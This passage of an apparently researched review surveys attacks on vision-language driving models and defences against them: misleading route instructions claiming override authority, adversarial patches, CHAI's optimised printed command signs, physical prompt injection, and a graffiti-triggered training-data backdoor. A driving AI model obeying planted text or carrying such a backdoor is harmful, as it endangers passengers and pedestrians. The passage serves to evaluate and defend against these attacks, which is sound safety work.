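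*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested LMDrive and BEVDriver, two research systems that depend on written instructions to navigate. It replayed the same CARLA routes with the same weather, traffic and random seed, and changed only the wording of the instructions. It used templates to produce eight versions in each of four families: paraphrases that kept the meaning, ambiguous versions that left out details such as the direction of a turn, noisy versions that contained typing errors, and misleading versions that claimed authority to override the route and gave wrong directions.

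The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

| Instructions | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full track | BEVDriver, full track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrased (change) | −14.9 | −9.0 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Ambiguous (change) | −15.2 | −9.8 | −7.1 | −17.7 |
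| Noisy (change) | −14.4 | −0.5 | +9.4 | −6.1 |
| Misleading (change) | −33.6 | −32.5 | −4.4 | −14.3 |

On the short routes, misleading instructions lowered both systems' scores by about 33 points. Nearly all of the drop came from unfinished routes. Completion fell by 29 points for LMDrive and 38 for BEVDriver, while the penalties changed little. The misled cars mostly got lost. Someone could use such instructions to divert a vehicle, which is a security problem, but a different one from causing a crash.

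The full-track result is harder to interpret because LMDrive scored 9.4 points higher with typing errors than without them, and the errors are unlikely to have helped it understand the route. Its baseline score was low, so small changes in timing may have decided whether it got past a difficult junction. Repeating the test with the original instructions would show how much the score varies between runs.

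The wording of the instructions also strongly affected the results. When Hamid and colleagues had GPT-4o write the variants instead of using templates, misleading instructions lowered BEVDriver's score on the short routes by 12.8 points instead of 32.5. Ambiguous ones lowered LMDrive's score by 33.8 points instead of 15.2. On the full track, noise lowered the score by 5.0 points instead of raising it by 9.4. The drop of about 33 points is therefore specific to one set of templates, and another set could lower scores by more or less.

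The penalty figures can also be misleading. On the full track, BEVDriver collected fewer penalties under all four families than with its original instructions, because it drove less of the route and so had fewer chances to break a rule.

### Ignoring instructions and resisting them

By these results, LMDrive and BEVDriver are vulnerable because they act on misleading text, and the Alpamayo models look resistant because they do not. A tester also has to check that a model follows legitimate instructions, because a model that ignores all instructions would pass a test that uses only malicious ones.

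*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a car follows instructions by starting each test twice from the same scene with the same seed. The instruction might be to turn left in one run and to go straight on in the other. Both are safe and possible, and the pair counts as a success only if the car follows the instruction both times. A car that always turns left would get half of the individual instructions right but none of the pairs. The researchers confirmed for every pair that a controller with access to the target could carry out both instructions.

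In CARLA, each system was tested on 64 pairs of opposite instructions in three wordings, for a total of 384 runs per system. The six main systems succeeded in 118 runs, and in 110 of those (93.2%) the same system failed the opposite instruction. LMDrive had the most successes, 47, but completed no pairs. Alpamayo 1.5 had 31 successes and completed two of its 192 pairs.

The AlpaSim result is the most relevant to the malicious instructions. Over 60 runs, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for driving. It followed 7 of the 60 instructions, but never both instructions in any of the 30 pairs. In one scene, the researchers asked it first to keep its lane and then to move left. It scored 100 for driving both times but never changed lanes. The larger Alpamayo 2 Super did little better, following 8 instructions and completing no pairs.

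When Alpamayo 1.5 ignores a malicious instruction, the most likely explanation is that it ignores most instructions. This still protects passengers today, but a language interface is meant to make the car follow instructions, and the protection would disappear if a developer trained the model to do that better. It also doesn't extend to garbled text, which changed the path even though clean commands hardly did.

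A few results suggest that the models do not ignore language completely. In CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 met a looser version of the criteria in 31% of the pairs, so some of its failures were incomplete attempts. It also completed both halves of one task, passing another vehicle in one run and following it in the other. LMDrive could not complete a pair in *Language2Drive*, yet wording clearly affected its driving in *ICR-Drive*, where it had large losses. Differences between the tests may explain this. *ICR-Drive* used the kind of route instructions on which LMDrive was trained, whereas *Language2Drive* used new maps, other kinds of request and stricter criteria.

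The tests also included six situations in which the passenger's request conflicts with safety. LMDrive stayed safe in five of them but gave an appropriate refusal in only two. Together, the six main systems failed all 24 trials that called for a safe substitute, such as a slower version of the requested manoeuvre. A fair test of resistance would pair each malicious instruction with a legitimate one that asks for a comparable manoeuvre in the same scene, and give credit only to a model that refuses the first and carries out the second.

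### Patches beside a simulated road

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed printed-style patches in CARLA to compare Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scene, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and a one-square-metre patch covers the advertisement on a bus shelter. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a two-square-metre patch covers a billboard. The attack was black-box and used a search program that kept changes to the patch if they brought the model's answer closer to a chosen unsafe one.

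| | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendation, crosswalk | 73.1% | 71.8% | 68.4% |
| Unsafe recommendation, highway | 79.2% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Both scenes combined | 76.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Baseline | 3.8% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Answers that mention the pedestrian, clean | 92.3% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| Answers that mention the pedestrian, with patch | 21.2% | 34.8% | 48.2% |

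The gap between attack and baseline is far too large to be due to chance. The differences between the three models are small, and the models' ranking changes from one scene to the other, so the study doesn't show that any of them is safer overall.

These figures are shares of video frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action, not shares of drives that ended in a crash. The paper calls the experiments closed-loop, but it describes capturing video sequences in CARLA and giving the frames to the models, and it counts frames until the car passes the patch. Apparently, the models' advice never moved the car. If so, the test was open-loop in that respect, and the study can't show whether a car would have recovered.

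The patches usually kept working for six to eight frames in a row, at half-second intervals. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop the attack. This is sound for the crosswalk, where three seconds is most of the approach. The highway figures are less consistent. They report that the attack failed beyond 30 m and within 5 m, but a car at 85 km/h covers the 25 m in between in about a second, which is enough for only two or three frames. The distance limits may apply only to the smaller patch.

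In the crosswalk tests, LeapVAD made the unsafe recommendation in 68.4% of frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%. These add up to 116.6%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of frames. However, the count of mentions relies on keywords and might include phrases such as "no pedestrian ahead". Reading a sample of the answers would show whether the model detected the pedestrian and still advised the car to accelerate.

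An attacker may not need to know which model a car uses. In a companion paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the group made a patch for each of the three models and tried it on the other two. The transferred patches kept 73% to 91% of their effect and produced the unsafe recommendation in 65% to 79% of frames. A second VLM added to check the first may therefore be fooled by the same patch.

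### Does the stated reasoning control the path?

Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that changes in the Alpamayo models' traces were only weakly correlated with changes in their paths. The tests with fog and camera noise seemed to show a strong link. According to the summary in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on monitoring driving models while they run, the path in those tests moved 5.3 times as far when the trace changed as when it stayed the same.

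The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The factor of 5.3 comes from comparing traces that changed with traces that did not, while *ReasonBreak* tests whether a larger change in meaning goes with a larger change in the path. The noise tests also found almost no relationship of this kind, since the amount of text that changed barely predicted how far the path moved.

The studies also disturbed different inputs. Fog alters the images, which can change both the trace and the path. Garbled text leaves the images clear, so the model can still use them to plan the same path even if its trace changes. *ReasonBreak*'s measure of excess error can also miss a path that moves from one side of the recorded line to the other, which weakens any correlation between changes in the trace and changes in the path.

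Neither study can show whether the trace causes anything, because neither edits the trace directly. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited it in CARLA for *VLADriveBench*. At every step, they replaced the model's trace with their own and left all other inputs alone. As a control, they removed the model's trace and put it back unchanged, which made exactly zero difference in open loop.

With Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road, inserting a braking trace about a car ahead shortened each plan by an average of 0.39 m over the next two seconds, while a trace that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 m. These effects were small, but when the car drove with the braking trace inserted, it was 2.1 m behind the normal run after two seconds, 10.2 m behind after four and 20.1 m behind after 5.9. The gap grew because each slightly slower plan made the next one start at a lower speed, so an open-loop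 test would have missed nearly all of it.

The effect was three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1. In a third model, ORION, it did not depend on what the words meant. One of ORION's own traces shortened its planned path, but the same words in random order shortened it just as much, and a single repeated word shortened it nearly twice as much. Yet ORION's stated intentions matched its actions better than those of either Alpamayo model. A close match between a model's stated intentions and its driving is therefore poor evidence that the words control the driving.

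Chembu and colleagues call the reasoning "functionally decorative". Besides inserting contradictory traces, they removed the reasoning altogether, and the path stayed nearly the same as long as the model had its images and its record of motion. Manalu and colleagues likewise found that editing the trace changes the path much less than blanking the cameras. These results show that the images influence the path much more than the trace does, but not that the trace has no influence. For Alpamayo 1.5, both the edited traces and the empty-road test showed some influence.

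The empty road was also where the trace could most easily influence the path, because nothing in the images conflicted with it. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues report that visible objects limit the trace's influence, and they treat their figures as upper bounds because neither Alpamayo model was trained on CARLA images. These results suggest that the trace shifts Alpamayo 1.5's path slightly and R1's less, but that a small shift repeated at every step can matter on a clear road. Attacking the images would still be a more effective way to change the path.

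### What a simulator leaves out

A breach rate measured in simulation depends on how the model reacts to simulated images, which can differ from how it reacts to a real street. On one quiet suburban route in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. A tester who saw only the first four runs could have blamed an attack for a failure caused by a mismatch between the model and the simulator.

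AlpaSim avoids some of this by rebuilding scenes from real recordings. These scenes are usually most accurate near the recording car's route, so the images become less reliable when an attack pushes the simulated car off it. If other road users follow their recorded movements, they won't brake for a car in the wrong lane, and the test will count collisions that a human driver would have avoided. If software controls them, the collision count depends on how well the software imitates people, including when they panic.

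Timing is also easy to get wrong, because a simulator can pause traffic while the model computes. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that the delay before an output grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning trace, and their corrupted text sometimes doubled that length. A test shows the harm from this delay only if the simulated traffic keeps moving while the model writes.

Most of these tests also run the model without the safeguards a production car may have, such as rule-based checks, emergency braking, a second planner and a driver. The model's failure rate in these tests shows how often those safeguards would have to act, but not whether they would stop a bad plan in time.

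Simulation also can't show how often corrupted text or hostile signs appear on real roads, because the tester chooses how many to include.

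## Tests with printed signs, patches and physical vehicles

An attacker who prints a sign doesn't need access to a car's software, because the camera photographs the sign along with the rest of the street. In the scene with the stopped van, the attacker would only need to tape a sheet of paper to the van's back door.

An attacker who tapes up a printed sheet has much less control than one who edits an image file and can set the value of every pixel. The attacker using the sheet can't choose the lighting or the car's distance, viewing angle and speed when its camera records the sheet.

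### What distance, angle, light and motion do to a sign

The size of a letter in the image shrinks in proportion to its distance:

height in pixels = *f* × real height ÷ distance

Here *f* is the focal length of the camera in pixels. If the model receives images 448 pixels wide, as in NVIDIA's description of Alpamayo R1, *f* is about 836 for a camera with a narrow 30° view and about 129 for one with a wide 120° view. At 10 m, a letter 20 cm tall is 17 pixels tall in the narrow view and less than 3 in the wide one. If the model needs about 8 pixels to read a letter (a rough assumption), the sign is readable from 21 m with the narrow camera and from only 3 m with the wide one. At 50 km/h, the car covers 21 m in 1.5 seconds.

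Angle matters less at first, because a flat sign must turn by 60° before its apparent width halves. Glare and darkness reduce the contrast between the letters and their background, and a printer may not reproduce the colours that worked on a screen.

The car's motion smears the letters while the shutter is open. In the narrow view, a sign 15 m ahead and 3 m to the side of a car travelling at 50 km/h moves across the image at about 155 pixels per second. A 10-millisecond exposure smears it by 1.5 pixels. In poor light, a 30-millisecond exposure would smear it by almost 5 pixels, which is a lot for letters only 11 pixels tall.

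A trial with a slow robot in a corridor avoids most of these difficulties, so its breach rate may be higher than that of a car on a fast road, even if both use the same model.

### How CHAI designs a sign

The most detailed study of printed commands is *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", or AI that controls a physical machine. *CHAI* assumes an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or its network and can't see the model's parameters, but who knows the developer's standing instructions to the model and can test signs on the same model beforehand. Learning the instructions and testing signs would both be harder with a carmaker's private model than with a public chatbot.

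The attack has two stages. In the first, a separate language model proposes a short command. A program pastes the command, in plain, high-contrast colours, into a set of images and checks whether the target model gives the answer the attacker wants. The separate model then receives the results and proposes another command. This repeats until there is a short list, which the researchers limited to ten phrases to save computing time.

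In the second stage, the program chooses a phrase from the list together with the colours of the letters and the background. It uses the cross-entropy method, which starts with every option equally likely, tries a sample, and makes options like the most successful ones more likely in the next round. The aim is to maximise

number of images in which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer

A single sign has to work on all the images, because the attacker can't know which frame the camera will capture. In a test with a drone that had to choose a roof to land on, signs designed for one image each succeeded 84% of the time on those images but only 48% on new ones. A shared sign succeeded 73% of the time on the original images and 71% on new ones. ADvLM had made the same point about pixel patterns.

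The paper presents font, size and placement as part of the search, but the program varied only the phrase and the two colours in the driving tests. The results therefore provide little evidence about how large a sign must be or where it must stand.

### Which rate belongs to which test

CHAI's headline attack success rate for driving, 81.8%, comes from GPT-4o answering questions about recorded street photographs. The sign was added to the photographs with software, so this test did not use printed signs. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the driving command the attacker wanted.

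In the test they call "DriveLM", the researchers attacked two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 (an open model with 8 billion parameters), rather than a model trained for driving. They asked both models DriveLM's questions about six camera views. On the same photographs, InternVL2.5's rate was 54.7%.

Those were the photographs used to design the signs. The researchers also tried the signs on new images and, in a separate trial, printed them and showed them to a small robotic car:

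| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs, sign added by software | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, printed sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |
| Drone choosing a roof, new images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
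| Drone identifying a police car, new images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The rates with a sign understate the gap between the models. InternVL gave the attacker's command for a third of the new street photographs even without a sign, so adding one raised its rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. The paper gives margins of about 15 points on both InternVL rates, so the sign may have had little effect on that model in this test.

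Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is more vulnerable because it reads text better. If so, models will become easier to attack with signs as they get better at reading, unless they also get better at judging which text to follow. Another possible explanation is that InternVL often changes its answer for no clear reason, which makes it hard to steer reliably. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

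### Words, colours and languages

Small changes in a sign's appearance can determine whether the model follows it. In one example, GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go ahead. When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, the model went ahead.

To separate the two stages, they repeated the driving test with parts of the method removed, counting only cases in which the attacker wanted the car to proceed:

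| Sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase from the list, optimised colours | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| Phrases from the list, plain colours | 66.2% | 50.6% |
| Phrase and colours chosen together | 84.2% | 55.2% |

The paper concludes that the words matter more than their appearance. The drone tests strongly support this. When GPT-4o had to identify a police car, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 87% of the time, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours never succeeded. The difference is much smaller in the driving test, probably because even the "random" phrase came from a list of commands already selected in the first stage.

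Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also made the model choose a left turn. This could help an attacker, because people nearby may not understand the sign. But the paper gives only one example of each and no breach rates, so it doesn't show that other languages work as well as English.

The evidence on weather is also limited. The researchers used software to add rain to the images and still found rates of 63% to 80%, but only in the two drone tasks. In a single driving example, a sign changed GPT-4o's recommendation from stopping to turning left at a junction with an ordinary stop sign.

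Signs were more effective than a conventional patch in the paper's only comparison of the two. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the rate of unsafe drone landings from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. The comparison is rough because the researchers used a different model, LLaVA, for the patches. However, patches beside a simulated road misled other driving models in about three-quarters of frames. Access to InternVL's parameters made the signs no more effective, so developers may gain little protection against printed words by keeping a model's parameters secret.

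### Recognising pedestrians and turning anyway

In the paper's main driving example, pedestrians are crossing in front of the car. GPT-4o recommends braking to avoid hitting them when there is no sign, but it recommends turning left when the sign is present. Turning left is unsafe because they are still crossing.

The model still identified the pedestrians, the other vehicles and the traffic signals in its answers to the earlier questions. It failed later, when the sign influenced its choice of action more than the pedestrians did. Better pedestrian detection would not have prevented this error, but a separate check that compares the chosen manoeuvre with the positions of detected people might have.

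The model's explanation was that the traffic signal and road markings indicated a left turn. The quoted reason doesn't mention the added sign, so an engineer who read only that would probably be misled into looking first for a misread traffic light.

GPT-4o's explanation in the robotic car test was more revealing. It included the words on the sign and a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then used the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. A person or program checking that answer could at least find the source of the error. The paper doesn't include counts of each kind of explanation.

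### The trial with a small robotic car

The researchers tested the printed signs on a model car from the Berkeley Autonomous Race Car project. The car is about a tenth the size of a real one and has a camera at the front. A second robot stood in its way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers attached the sign to the second robot or placed it to one side, and varied the lighting and positions.

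The paper defines a successful attack as one that makes the car move forward and collide. But it describes taking photographs with the car's camera and asking the models for a command, so the rates in the table appear to count wrong commands rather than collisions. A wrong command for one photograph may not last long enough to cause a crash, and the paper doesn't give the car's speed or stopping distance.

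For the runs without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs. A better control would have replaced each sign with a harmless one of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the words and how much from the presence of a sign.

CHAI clearly reports that the model's choice moved a vehicle in only one test, which used a simulated drone. The drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with a sign. Choosing between two roofs is simpler than driving past a sign, because a car keeps replanning as its view changes.

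Press reports sometimes merged these results. The headline of The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* also says that the sign can "steer it toward pedestrians". Researchers tested the printed signs on a model car with no people present, and pedestrians appeared only in recorded photographs with digital signs. TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* correctly notes that all the testing was done in simulated or controlled environments.

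### CAD and the fall in route completion

CAD, an attack published in 2025, targets the whole chain from perception to decision. A driving VLM may first name the important objects, then predict what each will do, and then choose an action, so an early error can affect the action. One part of CAD tries to disrupt this chain, and another tries to lead the model into a risky reading of the scene.

CAD was tested on several driving VLMs and then in a trial with physical vehicles, in which route completion fell by 61%. The vehicles were probably small robots, because the work cites NVIDIA's JetBot and AgileX's LIMO, two wheeled research robots that fit on a desk and are much lighter and slower than a car.

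As in *ICR-Drive*, an unfinished route may mean only that the vehicle stopped or got lost. The size of the fall in completed routes also depends on whether the 61% is measured in percentage points or relative to the normal rate. If the robots normally completed 90% of their routes, the first would leave 29% and the second about 35%.

To apply the figure to a car, a reader would need to know the robots' speed and stopping distance, and whether any other software operated between the model's answers and the wheels.

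### Signs designed without the target's question

CHAI's attacker knows the model's instructions and can practise on the model. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who may know the system's name but never sees the question it is answering or tests a sign on it.

The method first tests many phrases offline and keeps those that models read reliably and tend to follow. It then looks for a place where a sign is likely to attract the model's attention without looking odd to people. In simulated indoor and city environments, the method succeeded in 70% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and task. On an unmanned ground vehicle with a camera, its success rate stayed above 80% as distance, text rotation, lighting and motion blur varied.

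This is better evidence than CHAI's that printed words can still work as attacks under physical conditions, but it isn't evidence about road driving. The tasks were answering questions about a scene, planning and navigation, and one of the paper's examples is a request for directions in a shopping centre. The 98% figure comes from simulation. Ling and colleagues also note that the need for fast responses currently limits the use of such models in safety-critical control.

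In one of their smaller experiments, they gave four models a name and asked them to count the traffic lights in an image that also contained written commands. The models were more likely to follow a command that matched their assigned name. This suggests a further weakness if a carmaker advertises its assistant's name and includes it in the model's instructions, because an attacker could use that name in a command.

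A driving scene gives an attacker good clues about what the model will be asked. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies the same kind of attack on wearable devices, assumes that the attacker knows only the type of scene and therefore which questions are likely. The attacker picks the text with the highest average success over those questions. Beside a crosswalk, the likely questions are easy to guess because almost every approaching car has to decide whether to stop, so keeping the exact question secret would not hide much.

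### A trigger painted on a wall

Graffiti can also trigger a backdoor. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that activates only when the model receives both specific graffiti and a particular cross-language expression. The model then adds malicious content to an answer that otherwise looks plausible.

This attack needs much more preparation than a printed sign, because the attacker first has to tamper with the training data. The attack then works only if the wall is painted and the expression also reaches the model.

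The double trigger makes the backdoor hard to find by chance. If 1 in 100 test images contains the right graffiti and 1 in 1,000 text inputs contains the right expression, only 1 in 100,000 random pairings of image and text will contain both. A model could pass a large test of either graffiti or mixed-language commands and still contain the backdoor.

Physical attacks also affect systems without a language model. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make camera software misjudge the distance to an obstacle. If a car relied on that software to check the reasoning module's plans, an attacker could target the check as well.

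### Vehicles in use and what incident reports can reveal

None of these studies tested a production car, and neither the papers nor the press coverage of CHAI describes an attack on one that uses a language model. Ismail wrote in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (February 2026) that such signs are not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

The driving tests gave images to a language model and scored its command, with no second planner or automatic braking that could override it. They therefore don't show that CHAI can push an AI through redundant safety measures, which Ismail also argues makes it more alarming than older attacks. Only a test of a complete car could show whether a sign can get past such safeguards.

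Researchers can test production cars without the manufacturer's help. Ismail links to an earlier study in which small stickers on the ground fooled Tesla's Autopilot. That attack exploited how the car followed lane markings, so it doesn't show how a language model would respond to a written command. A similar trial on a closed track could test this.

In the CHAI paper, Burbano and colleagues' closest example from real traffic is a report that a construction worker's hand signals confused a Waymo taxi. The worker was giving a legitimate instruction, not attacking the car.

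A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that cars resist them. The number of reports depends on several things at once:

expected reports = attempts × breach rate × chance that a breach causes a reportable crash × chance that someone identifies the cause

Suppose people made 100 attempts with a sign that worked 80% of the time, so about 80 succeeded. If 5% of those caused a reportable crash and investigators recognised the cause in 10% of the crashes, the expected number of reports identifying the sign as the cause would be 0.4, so there would probably be none.

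Official incident data, such as the crash reports that companies file with the US road-safety agency NHTSA, could still reveal a pattern, such as several unexplained manoeuvres at the same spot. A crash in which the car's cameras recorded an unusual sign would also be worth investigating. But crash data will miss most cases in which a driver brakes in time or the car only takes a wrong turn. The sign may also be gone before anyone looks for it. Burbano and colleagues describe an attacker who shows the message on a removable display and then deletes it.

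To show that a sign caused a crash, investigators would need the model's input images and text, its version, and the output it sent to the rest of the car. They could then run the same model repeatedly with the sign in the images and with the sign edited out. If the model gave the dangerous command about as often without the sign as with it, the sign was probably not the cause.

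## Defences and how they perform under test

A defence can correct the input before the language model reads it, change how the model reaches a decision, or check the manoeuvre it proposes. On the street with the stopped van, that could mean repairing a garbled order, recognising that "keep going" is dangerous here, or rejecting a path that runs through the crosswalk. Researchers have tried all three on driving models, but with different attacks and measures, so the sizes of the improvements can't be compared directly.

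### Correcting the text before the model reads it

Teymoorianfard and colleagues built a text normaliser against their own attack on the Alpamayo models. It applies fixed rules in five steps:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Remove characters that are neither letters nor digits.
3. Tidy the spacing.
4. Compare each word with a small fixed vocabulary and correct near matches.
5. Restore minimal formatting.

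They rejected using a language model to correct the text because it would take too long in a moving car. They also rejected a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because it needs a threshold and discards the command instead of repairing it.

On recorded drives, the normaliser cut Alpamayo 1's breach rate for the overall meaning of the reasoning trace from 83.6% to 42.8%, which is about the rate for Alpamayo 1.5 with no defence. The researchers report that the path breach rate also fell significantly.

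The number of remaining breaches is surprising, because fully repaired text would be the same on every try. Some words may have been too scrambled to match the vocabulary, or may have matched the wrong entry. The repaired text may also lack the original's capitals and punctuation, which could be enough to change the trace. Ordinary variation in the model's output could explain some of the rest. Running clean commands through the normaliser 100 times would help separate these causes, but the paper reports no such test.

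That test would also show whether the normaliser damages good commands. Removing punctuation turns "8.5" into "85" unless the last step restores the decimal point. If the vocabulary contained "right" but not "light", the fourth step could turn "stop at the light" into "stop at the right".

A small vocabulary suits the Alpamayo test, where much of the corrupted text may have been fixed wording. A real car would need the normaliser mainly for the passenger's own words, which are much harder to cover with a short list.

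Teymoorianfard and colleagues state that their defence does not address adaptive attacks, changes in meaning or attacks through images. If speech recognition transcribes "left" as "right", the normaliser cannot detect the error. It also does not process images, so it would miss a sign taped to a van.

### Predicting where an instruction would lead

*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the defence inside the driving model. The system first matches the passenger's words to one of six standard manoeuvres, such as following the road or turning left. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, then predicts the next 2.5 seconds if the car carried out that manoeuvre exactly. The prediction is a compressed description rather than a picture.

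The driving model receives this prediction, the front camera image and the instruction. Before it outputs any movement, it must output one of three labels: "strict" (carry out the instruction now), "cautious" (follow it while giving way to hazards) or "fallback" (override it). In the scene with the van, the instruction "keep going" should produce "cautious" while the end of the crosswalk is hidden and "fallback" if a child steps out.

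The researchers labelled each recorded scene for training by what an expert driving program did next. For example, they labelled a scene "fallback" if the program was instructed to turn but covered less than a tenth of the distance it could have. The trained model's label matched the one from these rules in 90% of 600 new frames, but in only 77% of those with a left turn.

For the adversarial test, they wrote 15 instructions that would be unsafe under any circumstances and gave each one at a critical moment on a CARLA route. They also ran the same routes without them:

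| System | Driving score, normal | Driving score, adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 95.7 | 76.0 | 19.7 |
| Basic version of the new model | 93.0 | 69.7 | 23.3 |
| SafeDriveVLA | 94.7 | 83.9 | 10.8 |

The basic version has neither the labels nor the predictions. SafeDriveVLA's score dropped about half as much as SimLingo's, but the test covered only 15 routes. The 8.9-point difference adds up to 134 points across all the routes, so one or two routes going from a perfect score to zero could account for it. The driving score also doesn't show how many of these runs ended in a collision.

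A larger test used 150 routes with instructions that would be acceptable elsewhere but were dangerous at that moment. The researchers paired it with a test on empty roads with green lights, where every instruction was safe to follow:

| System | Collisions, unsafe instructions | Traffic violations, unsafe instructions | Safe instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo with a safety tag | 60 | 61 | 55.6% |
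| Basic version of the new model | 46 | 47 | 55.1% |
| With labels | 40 | 10 | 59.8% |
| With labels and predictions (SafeDriveVLA) | 38 | 9 | 83.0% |

Collisions fell from 60 to 38, the result highlighted in the paper's abstract. The basic version had 46, so the new safety features account for 8 of the drop of 22. These features account for most of the reduction in traffic violations, and nearly all of that came from the labels. The predictions mainly helped the car follow safe instructions.

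SimLingo's safety tag, a marker in the prompt meant to make the model put safety first, reduced collisions only from 66 to 60, so prompting alone gave little protection here.

The predictions don't account for changes in speed, because each standard manoeuvre has one typical movement and the world model treats an order to accelerate as ordinary driving along the road. Six of the 15 adversarial instructions told the car to speed up, and the language model had to recognise the danger without a prediction of what the extra speed would do. The predictions are also an imperfect guide to hazards. Given one scene that would contain a hazard in two seconds and one that wouldn't, a detector using the predictions ranked them correctly 74% of the time. With the real future images it was correct only 79% of the time, so some of the errors come from the detector. Xie and colleagues say their method gives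 no formal safety guarantee.

### Checking the proposed action against rules

Traffic law is already written as rules, so a program can compare them with the action a model proposes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAuto*, do this with a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight:

probability of an outcome ∝ e^(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

Suppose the rule "at a stop sign, stop or slow down" has a weight of 3, the rule "do what the language model proposes" has a weight of 1, and the model proposes accelerating past a stop sign. Stopping satisfies only the first rule and scores e³, or 20.1. Accelerating satisfies only the second and scores e¹, or 2.7. If these are the only options, the network gives stopping a probability of 88%. The weights allow for exceptions, but they also let other rules override a safety rule if their combined weight is greater.

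SafeAuto raised the accuracy of high-level decisions on the DriveLM dataset by 13% over the best earlier method. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the system also retrieves similar past drives and trains the model differently to predict numbers. It also doesn't measure resistance to attack.

*GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules about a single moment miss dangers that develop over time. Its system, GuardAD, uses separate vision software to find other road users in the front camera image. It converts their positions and movements into true-or-false statements, such as "a bicycle is approaching from the front". It then combines the rules that these statements activate over the previous four time steps. For example, if a cyclist is approaching, the car must slow down or stop.

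When the driving model proposes an action that breaks an active rule, GuardAD asks it to answer again instead of replacing the action. GPT-4o turns the rule into a short written warning, which GuardAD adds to the driving model's prompt. As described, the procedure then accepts the second answer, even though the model could make the same mistake again.

The main test used scenes from real accidents involving vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. Two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen-3, separately judged whether each answer would lead to an accident:

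| Driving model | Judge | No defence | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 64.1% | 56.1% | 35.6% |
| DriveLM | Qwen-3 | 81.3% | 61.9% | 32.8% |
| Dolphins | GPT-4o | 89.3% | 67.2% | 32.5% |
| Dolphins | Qwen-3 | 92.4% | 75.6% | 41.4% |
| EM-VLM4AD | GPT-4o | 53.9% | 50.0% | 43.1% |
| EM-VLM4AD | Qwen-3 | 56.3% | 52.8% | 49.1% |

With GuardAD, the "accident rate" fell by an average of 32 percentage points when GPT-4o judged the answers and 36 when Qwen-3 did. The test involved no driving, so these rates are based only on the models' ratings of written answers. GPT-4o also wrote the warnings, which might bias its ratings towards the revised answers, but Qwen-3 did not, and its ratings showed a similar improvement. Both models could still rate an answer as safer merely because it mentions caution.

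Rules prevent some kinds of accident better than others. For DriveLM, GuardAD reduced accidents caused by breaking a traffic rule by 74% and those caused by another road user moving suddenly by 66%. It reduced accidents caused by the car's own bad decisions, where no rule was broken and nobody moved suddenly, by only 19%. Squeezing past the van with too little room could be one such decision. SafeAuto reduced accidents caused by rule-breaking by 56% but those caused by sudden movements by only 10%, which supports the argument for tracking events over time.

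In closed-loop CARLA tests, GuardAD raised DriveLM's route success rate from 8.5% to 12.3%. The paper calls this a 45.6% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but the car still failed about seven routes in eight.

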